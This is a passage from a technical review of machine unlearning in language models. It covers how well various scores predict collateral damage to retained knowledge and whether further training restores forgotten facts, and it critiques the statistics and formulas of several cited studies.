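In the ridge regression, the distance between centroids had the largest coefficient, −0.077, so damage was lower when the sets were further apart. Su and colleagues conclude that features comparing the two sets matter more than features of either set alone, but that conclusion depends mainly on centroid distance. The other comparison features they list had coefficients no larger than 0.037 in size, while four features of the forget set alone had coefficients between 0.044 and 0.061.

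Individual coefficients are also hard to interpret when features overlap. Variation in passage length within the forget set had a coefficient of −0.050 when counted in words and +0.044 when counted in characters. The two counts measure nearly the same property, so their effects must largely cancel. The very small p-values reported for all the coefficients also help little, because the thousands of pairs reuse forget and evaluation sets from only ten topics.

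Similarity within the forget set had a coefficient of +0.061, which suggests that uniform forget sets do more damage. *UPCORE* (2025) appears to find the opposite. It unlearned question–answer pairs from Wikipedia one topic at a time and found a strong correlation between higher variance in the model's hidden states across the forget questions and lower model utility after unlearning. The two findings can both be right, because *UPCORE* measures the total loss of utility, while the damage ratio divides by the amount of forgetting. A varied forget set could cause both more utility loss and more forgetting. The *UPCORE* result also shows that measuring the forget set can help predict damage even without comparing it to the retain data.

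Su and colleagues trained auditors for Llama on centroid features alone to test whether centroid distance explained all of the auditors' predictive accuracy. They report the results as Spearman correlations, which compare the predicted and actual rankings.

### How many pairs does a forecast put in the right order?

A Spearman correlation is hard to relate to a decision. A more practical question is how often the forecast correctly identifies the more damaging of two candidates. If predicted and actual damage follow a bivariate normal distribution, a Spearman correlation $\rho_s$ can be converted in two steps. The first gives the ordinary correlation $r$, and the second gives the share of pairs in the right order:

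$$r = 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi \rho_s}{6}\right), \qquad \text{share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

For $\rho_s = 0.56$, the ordinary correlation is 0.578 and the share is about 70%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The table shows the same conversion for the control experiment.

| Method | Centroid features only | Pairs in order | All 80 features | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
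| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 65% | 0.54 | 69% |
| NPO | 0.35 | 62% | 0.56 | 70% |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 71% | 0.59 | 71% |

The additional features improved the ordering by about 4 points for gradient ascent and 8 for NPO, but did not improve it for UNDIAL. The centroids alone therefore accounted for most of the auditor's advantage over chance.

These percentages are averages over all pairs, including those with nearly equal damage, whose order hardly matters. At a Spearman correlation of 0.56, the forecast would correctly order 84% of pairs whose actual damage differs by two standard deviations.

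A developer may also want to choose the safest of several candidates. Under the same assumptions, picking the lowest forecast out of ten gives damage 0.89 standard deviations below the average if the Spearman correlation is 0.56, 1.44 if it is 0.93, and 1.54 if the forecast is perfect. With a standard deviation of 0.14, the damage ratio would be about 0.12, 0.20 and 0.22 below average, respectively. The forecast with a correlation of 0.56 gets three pairs in ten wrong, but using it could still give more than half the reduction in damage that a perfect forecast would.

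The leverage scores that Xingjian Zhao and colleagues calculated on TOFU had Spearman correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 with damage to retained questions, which corresponds to ranking 59% to 67% of pairs in the right order. This doesn't show that leverage is a worse measure than centroid distance, because those scores rank single questions, while the auditor ranks sets of 50 passages, which averages out much of the random variation.

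### Conflicting rank correlations

Elsewhere, *PREUNLEARN* reports much higher rank correlations for the leave-one-topic-out test, using the best regression model in each setting. They reach 0.93 for gradient ascent, which would put about 89% of pairs in the right order. They are 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both models and at least 0.51 for NPO. For Llama under UNDIAL, the paper reports both 0.59 and at least 0.86 for what it describes as the same test, and it does not explain the difference.

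The $R^2$ values fit the higher figures better. An $R^2$ of 0.85, the best result for Llama under UNDIAL, requires an ordinary correlation of at least 0.92 between forecast and outcome. Under the bivariate normal model, the Spearman correlation would be above 0.9. A weaker regression model in the control experiment would not fully explain the gap, since even ridge regression had an $R^2$ of 0.76.

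The gap may arise because the two calculations compare different pairs. Separating same-topic pairs from the rest, and fragile evaluation sets from robust ones, raises the auditor's correlation over all pairs. The correlation could be far lower if calculated only within one topic or for one forget set at a time. If this explains the gap, the lower figures are the better guide for a developer choosing between similar candidates. The comparison between centroid features and all features is probably sound either way, as long as both came from the same calculation.

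Su and colleagues also varied the share of high-risk passages in the evaluation set. Predicted damage rose steadily with that share, while random resampling changed the prediction little, which shows that the auditor responds to the content of the evaluation set. The test can't determine which correlations are right, because it measured only predicted damage.

### Noise when the model forgets little

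The damage ratio becomes unstable when perplexity on the forget set hardly changes, because the denominator is close to zero. For example, if perplexity rises 1.05-fold on the forget set and 1.02-fold on the evaluation set, the damage ratio is 0.41. If random variation in training had made the rise on the forget set 1.04-fold or 1.06-fold, the ratio would have been 0.50 or 0.34. The same change of 0.01 would have almost no effect on the ratio if perplexity on the forget set had risen 5.20-fold.

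This may be one reason why damage from NPO is hard to predict. Every pair with the same forget set has the same denominator, so one unusual run shifts 100 damage ratios at once, and no feature of the text could predict the shift. But UNDIAL also changes perplexity only slightly, and its damage is the easiest to predict. Su and colleagues give a single range for the two methods, 1.05 to 1.65, so NPO may account for the low end and UNDIAL for the high end. Repeating some NPO runs with different random seeds would show how much of the variation in damage ratios is noise, and therefore how high the $R^2$ of any forecast could be.

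### The cost of training an auditor

A trained auditor needs little computation to forecast damage, but training one takes many unlearning runs. Su and colleagues used 90 forget sets for each combination of model and method. They ran everything on a single H100, a high-end data-centre processor, and the 100 unlearned models for one combination occupied about 1.5 terabytes. A developer with 20 candidate forget sets would do better to unlearn all 20 and measure the damage. An auditor saves work only if the developer has many more candidates than training runs or can reuse the auditor for later requests.

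An auditor trained for one setup may be difficult to reuse for another. The text features are the same whichever model is to be unlearned, so the auditor gets information specific to Llama or UNDIAL only from the damage in its training data. Su and colleagues trained and tested each auditor on the same model and method, with a fixed learning rate and number of epochs. Their results don't show whether an auditor trained on Llama would work for Qwen, or still work after a change in learning rate.

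A developer could rank candidates by centroid distance alone, without training anything, by assuming that nearer sets are damaged more. The control experiment suggests that this ranking might put between 62% and 71% of pairs in the right order, although the auditors in that experiment had training data. The experiment covered only Llama, and it may overstate the value of centroid distance because the encoder used to measure distance also defined the topics.

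### Untested methods and other kinds of damage

Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and they warn that methods that act on representations may show a different pattern. Damage from RMU may depend on how the target model represents the texts at the layers RMU edits, which a separate encoder can't measure. This is a serious gap for unlearning hazardous knowledge, because RMU was introduced in the same work as WMDP, a benchmark of that knowledge.

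*Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) examines the side effects of RMU on WMDP in three language models. Its method, MNEME, compares the original model with the unlearned one using a cross-coder, a network that learns a common set of features from the activations of both. This can reveal damage that no one thought to test for. Because MNEME requires an unlearned model, it can replace some of the evaluation after a run but can't forecast damage beforehand.

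Perplexity is also only a proxy for lost knowledge. The link between proximity and damage appears on at least one other measure, ROUGE-L, which scores how much wording two texts share in the same order. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) used it to compare answers from the original and unlearned models, and found that the answers differed more for retained examples closer to the forget set in representation space. But an answer can change in wording and still be correct, so ROUGE-L is also only a proxy for lost knowledge.

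Averages can hide complete failures on particular questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko et al., 2025) tested unlearned models on questions that the original models could answer. A language model judge gave the lowest score on a ten-point scale to 75.2% of the answers about adjacent knowledge and 98.7% of those about what the paper calls latent knowledge. Many of these answers were incomplete or gibberish. Because the probing was designed to find weak spots, these percentages don't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. But an evaluation set of 50 passages could include a few facts the model can no longer recall and still show only a modest average rise in perplexity, so an auditor trained to predict that average would miss them.

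## What else predicts damage, and does overlap add to it?

Measuring overlap is worthwhile only if simpler properties don't predict damage just as well. Damage might depend on how thoroughly the model memorised the forget set, how often the set's facts occur in the training data, or how the questions are worded. Researchers have turned each of these into a score, but several of the scores predict removal difficulty (how much unlearning it takes before the model forgets an example) rather than collateral damage.

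Under the first-order gradient rule, one example can be harder to unlearn than another without causing more damage. An example with gradient (0.1, 0) needs about 100 times as many steps of gradient ascent as one with gradient (1, 0) to raise its loss by the same amount. If the retain gradient is (0, 1), unlearning either example does no first-order damage.

### Memorisation

Zhao and colleagues use a memorisation score that compares models trained with and without a given example. If example $i$ in dataset $D$ has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score is

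$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $A$ is the training algorithm and the probabilities are taken over its random seeds. Suppose 99% of models classify a typical cat picture correctly after training on it, and 97% do so without having seen it. Its score is 0.02. A picture with the wrong label might score 0.95, because models rarely give it that label unless they have trained on it. Estimating the score takes many training runs, but a cheaper substitute based on the model's confidence gave similar results.

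Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 pictures each from CIFAR-10, and three more from CIFAR-100. For each dataset, one set contained the least memorised pictures, one the most memorised, and one those with memorisation scores nearest 0.5. Most methods had lower tug-of-war scores on more memorised sets, but SalUn and random relabelling scored higher on them.

The memorisation score is nearly the gap between the original model's accuracy and the retrained reference's. The original model therefore already matches the reference on the least memorised pictures, so an unlearning method has little to change. SalUn and random relabelling lower forget accuracy sharply, which brings them close to the reference on highly memorised pictures, since a retrained model often gets those wrong, but lowers accuracy too much on the others. These explanations concern accuracy on the forget set,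 so the experiment links memorisation to how hard pictures are to remove. It doesn't show that removing memorised pictures does more harm to retained ones.

Memorisation can still help a developer decide how to unlearn. Zhao and colleagues built a forget set from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at each of three memorisation levels. SalUn scored 0.731 when it removed all the images at once, 0.727 when it removed them in three random groups, and 0.887 when it removed them in order of memorisation. The score rose to 0.965 when the researchers left the least memorised images alone, fine-tuned on retain data for the middle group, and used SalUn only for the most memorised.

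### Frequency in the training data

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that appear more often in training data are harder to remove from language models. They trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million weights on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating one sixth of them ten times as often as the rest. They then unlearned answers to questions about either the people in the frequently repeated biographies or an equal number of the others.

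In the smallest model, scores on questions about the target group fell below 20%, whether that group was the frequent one or the rarer one. When the researchers asked the model to complete the biographies instead, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group. They found the same difference in larger models and with a second method, SimNPO. Training the model to answer "I don't know" hardly affected biography completion for either group.

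For real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, and counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. The median count in the frequent group was at least 100 times that in the rare group. When unlearning reduced general performance by the same amount for both groups, the model either forgot less of the frequent facts than of the rare ones, or stopped stating the frequent facts while still judging them true almost as confidently as before.

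This suggests that removing frequent facts as thoroughly as rare ones would do more collateral damage, although Krishnan and colleagues didn't compare damage at equal forgetting. Frequency describes only the fact to be removed, so it can't identify which retained facts will be damaged. The measured damage also depended on the test. In the smallest model, question answering about people in neither the forget set nor the retain set fell by about 25 points, while biography completion fell by only 10.

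Different definitions of success may explain the apparent conflict between the findings on frequency and memorisation. They seem to conflict because the least memorised pictures are usually typical ones that resemble many others. Most methods also left accuracy on those pictures high, which Zhao and colleagues count as success because the retrained reference model recognises them too. Krishnan and colleagues want the model to lose the fact itself, since a model retrained without any copy of an invented biography would not know it.

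### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add random noise $\delta$ to the weights and measure how much the probability of a text changes. If $P_t$ is the log-probability of the text's $t$-th token, their Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) is

$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_\delta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta + \delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\,\right|.$$

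A low MRD means that a text is hard to remove, despite the metric's name. Feng and colleagues found that, among ten texts from TOFU and ten from WMDP, those with lower MRD needed more updates to remove. The ranking was similar across unlearning methods. Frequent texts and texts with high initial probability had lower MRD, which agrees with the results on frequency. Texts with rare words or complex sentences had higher MRD.

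The formula has problems that might affect these comparisons. It adds up the changes without dividing by the number of tokens, so if all tokens respond equally, a text twice as long has twice the MRD and appears easier to remove. It also treats a change in log-probability from −0.001 to −0.002 the same as a change from −1 to −2. Feng and colleagues' theoretical explanation also contradicts their definition of MRD, in which a higher value means a text is easier to remove. They derive that MRD rises with curvature, but then say that higher curvature makes a text harder to remove.

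Their check compares MRD with the number of updates, so it tests removal difficulty. In a separate experiment, performance after unlearning varied considerably with the texts removed. NPO did better than GradDiff for most of them, but worse for some. They didn't test whether MRD predicts this variation.

### Circuit-guided difficulty

In *Toward Understanding Unlearning Difficulty*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) look at circuits, the connections between a model's components that contribute most to a given answer. The first author, Jiali Cheng, is not the Cheng of the aquarium fish experiment. They compute their score in three steps.

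1. Run trial unlearning to find examples that the model consistently forgets and examples that consistently resist.
2. Trace the circuits for both groups in the original model.
3. Trace the circuit for each new example and measure its similarity to the easy circuit, $s_E$, and the hard circuit, $s_H$.

The difficulty score is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

An example with similarities of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, which puts it on the easy side. The easy circuits mostly used connections in the early and middle layers, while the hard ones relied more on late layers and direct links to the output.

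The table compares TOFU's default forget set with one selected for high scores. Efficacy rises as the model's answers on the forget set share less wording with the correct answers. Before unlearning, efficacy was 22.0 and retain performance was 79.3. The last column is the drop in retain performance divided by the gain in efficacy.

| Method | Forget set | Efficacy | Retain performance | Retain loss per point of efficacy |
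|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | default | 43.4 | 78.3 | 0.05 |
| GradDiff | hard | 33.2 | 73.5 | 0.52 |
| NPO | default | 54.0 | 76.2 | 0.10 |
| NPO | hard | 35.7 | 72.8 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | default | 65.5 | 56.0 | 0.54 |
| SimNPO | hard | 47.9 | 55.1 | 0.93 |
| UNDIAL | default | 68.3 | 56.3 | 0.50 |
| UNDIAL | hard | 57.9 | 55.6 | 0.66 |

On average, efficacy was 14.1 points lower on the hard set, but retain performance was only 2.4 points lower, so the score mainly predicts how hard a forget set is to remove. Still, unlearning the hard set did slightly more damage while removing less, so damage per unit of forgetting was higher with all four methods. This is some evidence that the score also predicts collateral damage, but it is imperfect because the calculation uses the same starting figures for both forget sets, and changing the forget set also changes which examples are in the retain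 set.

The score requires the trial runs in the first step, although Jiali Cheng and colleagues describe it as available before unlearning. Here, those runs use the same collection as the final test, so the score may succeed partly by finding examples similar to ones that have already resisted unlearning.

They also compared their score with MRD, reversed so that a high value means hard. The correlation across TOFU examples was −0.27, so examples that one score rates as hard tend to look slightly easier on the other. If both scores correlated equally with actual removal difficulty, each of those correlations could be at most $\sqrt{(1 - 0.27)/2} \approx 0.60$. At least one score must therefore be a fairly limited guide to how hard a single example is to remove.

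### Requests that don't match what the model learned

A removal request can omit facts the model learned or include facts it never learned. Kim and colleagues call this forget-set misalignment and tested both cases on 20 TOFU authors. For each author, they took five learned facts to remove, five learned facts that the request omitted, and five facts the model had never seen. They applied 60 steps of gradient ascent, first to only the learned facts in the request and then with the unseen facts added. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

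| Questions | Original model | Only learned facts requested | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

To find out whether forgetting spreads to the omitted facts, Kim and colleagues subtract the rise in retain loss from the rise in loss on those facts. By the first-order rule, the difference after one step of size $\eta$ is

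$$\Delta L_{\text{omitted}} - \Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\,\big(g_F \cdot g_{\text{omitted}} - g_F \cdot g_{\text{retain}}\big).$$

It stayed near zero throughout unlearning. The omitted facts became less likely, but the drop was barely larger than for facts about other people. Someone who leaves a detail out of a deletion request therefore can't rely on the model forgetting it along with the rest. The result is also evidence against using a shared subject to predict damage, at least on TOFU.

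When the request includes $n_L$ learned and $n_N$ never-learned facts, the rise in retain loss splits into two parts:

$$\Delta L_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\left(\frac{n_L}{n_L + n_N}\; g_L \cdot g_{\text{retain}} + \frac{n_N}{n_L + n_N}\; g_N \cdot g_{\text{retain}}\right).$$

Both fractions are one half here, and the inner product for never-learned facts was much larger, perhaps partly because large errors lengthen gradients.

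The two runs forgot the learned facts about equally, so their damage can be compared fairly. Adding never-learned facts to the forget request reduced the probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.658 to 0.412, but the ROUGE-L score for the wording of those answers fell only from 0.640 to 0.609. The addition also doubled the number of questions in the request, so some of the extra damage may come from its size.

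Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger forget sets that they generated without the original data. Their method, CONFS, prompts the model for claims about a person and discards those that the model doesn't generate consistently.

| How the forget set was generated | Never-learned share | Gradient cosine, never-learned and retain | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall by a language model | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 |
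| Probing procedure from RWKU | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Across the three forget sets, damage rises with gradient alignment, as the overlap hypothesis predicts, but it also rises with the share of facts the model never learned. Three sets are too few to separate their effects. The two may also be part of the same explanation, since adding never-learned facts may align the gradients.

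### The form of the question

Memorisation, frequency, MRD and circuit scores all describe the data to be removed. Syntax can also help identify which retained questions a model will answer less well after unlearning. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, unlearned facts about chosen entities and compared several groups of retained questions. Performance dropped most on questions with sentence structures similar to those of the removed questions. They suggest that syntax may matter more than subject area or links between entities. Using the syntactically similar questions as retain data preserved performance on them, and preserved performance on the remaining groups at least as well as other choices of retain data did.

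*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes these syntactic neighbours from two kinds based on content. Direct neighbours have an explicit link to the target, while indirect neighbours share a property with it, such as a profession. For the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi, indirect neighbours would include Leonardo Bruni and Petrarch.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a study of how removed knowledge returns, offers a simple way to measure similarity of form. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, $d(s_1, s_2)$, and calculates

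$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}.$$

"Where was Anna born?" and "Where was Ivan born?" differ by four edits out of 20 characters, so their similarity is 0.80. The first question means the same as "What is Anna's birthplace?", but their similarity is only 0.42. The measure ignores meaning, so it is useful for separating a question's form from its topic, although it captures spelling and length as well as grammar.

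Syntax could explain why Kim and colleagues saw nearly equal damage to facts about the same authors and about other authors, since TOFU's questions are similar in form throughout. It could also explain why Maini and colleagues found more damage to knowledge of other invented authors than to knowledge of real authors or world facts, which they took as a sign of knowledge entanglement. The difference could also reflect when the knowledge was learned. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found that entities introduced by fine-tuning were more vulnerable during unlearning than those learned in pre-training, and TOFU's invented authors all come from fine-tuning.

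### Does overlap still predict damage once the rivals are known?

Only a few studies compare overlap with other predictors on the same unlearning runs. On TOFU, Xingjian Zhao and colleagues' leverage scores predicted damage only about as well as a retained question's loss or gradient length. Su and colleagues included text length and vocabulary among their 80 features, but their control experiment measured how much these add to centroid distance, not the reverse. Their features also left out memorisation, training frequency and the target model's loss.

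Zhao and colleagues studied memorisation and overlap in separate forget sets. Average memorisation rose with the entanglement score in the sets built to vary overlap, and they left the interaction between memorisation and overlap to future work. None of these studies holds memorisation, frequency, loss, length and syntax fixed together, so it is an open question whether overlap would still predict damage if they were all fixed.

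Controlling for even one rival could change the answer a great deal. Suppose overlap has a correlation of 0.4 with damage, syntactic similarity has a correlation of 0.5 with damage, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. With syntax held fixed, the correlation between overlap and damage is

$$\frac{0.4 - 0.7 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.5^2)}} \approx 0.08.$$

In this example, nearly all of overlap's apparent predictive power comes from its link with syntax.

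### A regression and a matched experiment

A regression could control for most of the rivals without measuring each one, provided that researchers test every retained example after unlearning each of many forget sets. Let $d_{ij}$ be the rise in loss on retained example $j$ once the model has forgotten set $i$ to a fixed degree. The regression is

$$d_{ij} = a_i + b_j + \beta\, o_{ij} + \gamma\, s_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

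where $o_{ij}$ is overlap, $s_{ij}$ is syntactic similarity and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error. The term $a_i$ absorbs everything about the forget set alone, including its memorisation, frequency, length and difficulty scores. Similarly, $b_j$ absorbs the retained example's starting loss, gradient length, frequency and text length. If $\beta$ stays clearly above zero, overlap predicts damage beyond all of these.

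Suppose forget set A raises the loss on two retained questions by 0.5 and 0.3, while forget set B raises both by 0.4. If the first question were simply more fragile, B should also have harmed it more. The 0.2 difference under A must therefore depend on how A relates to each question, such as through overlap or shared syntax. The regression would also need terms for other relationships between a forget set and a question, such as a shared label or subject.

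Su and colleagues' experiment already has this structure. Researchers could add syntactic similarity and rerun the analysis without running more unlearning, although they would have to adjust for the different amounts of forgetting. Because pairs that share a set are not independent, they should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole forget and evaluation sets. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 with 80% power takes about 780 independent pairs.

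A matched experiment would rely less on the regression having the right form. The invented biographies of Krishnan and colleagues would suit it because researchers can choose each fact's frequency and sentence template. They could compare retained facts that match in frequency, length, template and starting loss but differ in overlap with the forget set. The models are also small enough to retrain without the forget set, which would provide a reference. For real-world facts, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* provides retained questions at several levels of similarity in meaning, with separate tests for syntax and wording.

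For gradient measures, a small $\beta$ would not mean that the inner product is useless as a forecast, because holding the loss fixed removes some of what the inner product is meant to capture. To judge its practical value, a developer could train one forecasting model on the other predictors alone and another with overlap added, then compare their errors on forget sets not used to train either model.

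## Does overlap predict whether removed knowledge returns?

Further training can restore knowledge that was removed from a model, even when the new training text doesn't contain the removed answers. Overlap could explain this relearning, because training on text that shares structure with the forgotten material may also restore that material, but relearning studies and damage studies compare different things.

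| | Damage studies | Relearning studies |
|---|---|---|
| Data compared | forget set and retain set | forget set and later training data |
| Model that supplies internal measurements | usually the original | usually the unlearned |
| Outcome | loss of other knowledge | return of forgotten knowledge |

An overlap measure can predict either unlearning damage or the return of removed knowledge without predicting the other. Unlearning a forget set that resembles nothing in the retain set should do little damage, but a later user could still train the model on text very similar to the forget set, which might restore the removed knowledge. Unlearning also changes the model's internal representations, and RMU does this by design. Two texts with similar representations in the original model may therefore have very different ones afterwards.

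### Topical relevance

*BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether relearning depends on how close the new training text is to the forgotten topic. It used questions from WMDP and questions about the Harry Potter novels and the famous people in RWKU. For each, it used training text of high, medium and low relevance. For Harry Potter, these were a description of the main character, general material about wizards and magic, and "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text.

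The table shows how much of the original model's answers reappeared in answers to the forget questions, measured by ROUGE-L. A score of 1 would mean complete recovery.

| Questions | Method | Unlearned | High relevance | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
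| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Recovery increased with relevance in eight of the nine rows. Hu and colleagues conclude that recovery "seems to be correlated" with relevance. They also say every kind of text improved the score, but the filler text lowered it in all three RWKU rows.

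Some of the apparent recovery may be the model learning answers anew from the high-relevance text, rather than removed knowledge returning. The Harry Potter text reproduced in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* gives Harry's birthday and mentions the Deluminator that Dumbledore left to Ron, and both facts answer questions in the test.

ROUGE-L also counts any shared wording. After gradient ascent on WMDP, the model's answers had a perplexity of 229 under the original model, compared with 1.5 for the original's own answers. Further training could therefore raise the score by making the sentences readable again, without bringing back any hazardous knowledge. Giving a retrained reference model the same further training would show how much of the rise comes from fluency, but Hu and colleagues had no such model.

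### Equal training

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* points to another problem with the comparison. Hu and colleagues trained on each relevance set for a fixed number of passes, but the sets differed in size, so the model received more updates from the larger ones. Recovery also rose and fell during training. On WMDP with NPO unlearning, medium-relevance text overtook high-relevance text after two steps.

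The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the same number of steps for all sets and recorded the best score each set reached at any step. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. Medium-relevance text often did nearly as well as high-relevance text, and on Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as the other two.

Taking the best step makes sense for estimating the worst case, but it also picks up lucky fluctuations, which can narrow the gap between sets. The result is good evidence that unequal training inflated the effect of topic, but it doesn't show that topic has no effect.

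### Similar wording

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* used TOFU to separate topic from wording. The researchers made a Llama-2 model forget 10 invented authors, then tested whether it could still give their full names. A typical question gives an author's birthplace and birth date and asks for the name. The researchers compared two sets of further training data, measuring each set's similarity to the name questions by character edits.

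| Further training data | Authors | Questions | Similarity to the name questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topically relevant | the forgotten ones | anything except their full names | 0.23 |
| Syntactically similar | retained ones | their full names | 0.45 |

The syntactically similar set restored more of the forgotten names than the topically relevant set after gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the syntactically similar set restored names within a few updates, while the topically relevant set restored none. The pattern also held for Phi-1.5, a smaller model.

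The experiment includes the control that BLUR lacks, a model that had never seen the 10 authors. The researchers gave it the same further training, and it produced none of the authors' names at any point they checked. The recovered names must therefore come from knowledge that unlearning left behind.

The topically relevant data contain the names, as in a statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the test question gives the birthplace and asks for the name. The syntactically similar questions match the test in both wording and the kind of fact requested. The comparison therefore shows that sharing an author matters less than sharing a form of question, but not how much of the effect comes from syntax alone.

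The researchers also use syntax to explain the BLUR results, with weaker evidence.

| Questions | High relevance | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.177 |
| Harry Potter | 0.189 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| RWKU | 0.225 | 0.222 | 0.188 |

For WMDP and RWKU, syntactic similarity follows the same order as topical relevance, so these benchmarks can't separate the two. The Harry Potter values differ by only 0.013. Length also limits the score, since turning a 60-character question into a 300-character sentence takes at least 240 insertions, which keeps the pair's similarity at or below 0.20. Differences as small as 0.013 may reflect sentence length as much as grammar.

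### Representations and gradients after unlearning

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also measured similarity inside the unlearned TOFU models. It compared the name questions with the further training data using two cosines, one between their average activations at the last token and one between their average loss gradients. Both cosines were substantially higher for the syntactically similar set than for the topically relevant one, under all three unlearning methods, and recovery was higher too.

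Gradient alignment should predict the start of relearning for the same reason it predicts the start of damage. If a forgetting step raises the loss on a group of retained examples by 0.24, an ordinary training step of the same size on those examples lowers the forget loss by about 0.24. This symmetry holds only when both steps start from the same weights, but relearning starts from the unlearned model, whose gradients may be quite different from the original model's.

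Unlearning itself may have created part of the alignment. The researchers split each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, such as the name. The ratio of average template loss to average keyword loss rose throughout unlearning, so the method was suppressing the template more than the keywords.

Suppose the model almost never starts the template, but still gives a forgotten name a high probability once it has written the template. It will appear to have forgotten the name, but training on other authors' names restores the template, and the name can follow. In such a model, all the name questions would produce large errors on the same template words, so their gradients would be similar. That similarity might be much weaker in the original model, where the template causes hardly any error, so a measurement taken after unlearning doesn't show what a developer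 could have predicted beforehand.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* tests this account with its remedy, which uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the forget questions in varied forms. Paraphrasing cut their similarity to questions about the retained authors' names from 0.45 to 0.22. With gradient ascent on the paraphrases, the loss ratio settled near 1. After 50 unlearning steps, further training on the retained authors' names no longer brought back the forgotten names.

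Collateral damage also fell. After unlearning, the average score on retained authors was 0.31 with paraphrases and 0.16 without them, although scores on world facts hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to faster forgetting, since the model needed fewer unlearning steps. Lower similarity between forget and retain questions therefore coincided with less relearning and less damage, but the paraphrases also sped up forgetting.

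### A graph of the forgotten knowledge

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) ask whether facts with more links to other facts within the forgotten subject are more likely to survive unlearning. They prompt the unlearned model without training it further, so their test measures leakage, not relearning.

They built one graph from the Harry Potter books and one from Wikipedia articles about United States senators who served between 2000 and 2010. Each node is a person, place, object or event, and an edge joins two nodes that appear together in the text. The score of a prompt $x$ is

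$$\text{DWIS}(x, R) = \sum_{n \in N_x} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n, R)},$$

where $N_x$ is the set of entities the prompt names, $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often it names entity $n$, and $R$ is a set of central entities, such as the main characters. The number of hops is the shortest path from $n$ to any member of $R$.

A prompt that names Harry once and a character two hops from the centre twice scores $1 + 2 \times 0.85^2 = 2.45$. One that names five main characters once each scores 5. The score is roughly a count of the names in the prompt, with obscure names counting for less. Each mention adds at most 1, yet Shah and colleagues report a prompt that scores 71.2. Unless that prompt contains at least 72 mentions, they must have calculated the score differently from the formula.

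The score describes links within the subject to be removed and contains no information about the retain set. It therefore measures a different kind of entanglement from forget–retain overlap, as Shah and colleagues say.

### The sign reversal

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, using 1,200 prompts about each subject. They applied two unlearning methods. WHP, named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*, trains the model to continue forget prompts with generic text. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retain data close to those of the original model. The table shows the average correlations between the score and the accuracy of the model's responses.

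| Model | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.39 to +0.51 | 15–26% |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 3–11% |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | 2–6% |

The correlation changed sign under GA+KL for all four models and both subjects. Shah and colleagues argue that WHP overrides the model's answers but leaves the routes to the knowledge intact, so well-connected facts remain easier to recall. They suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly changes the weights that connected facts share, which harms the facts with the most links most. Uniform suppression would weaken the correlation but not reverse it.

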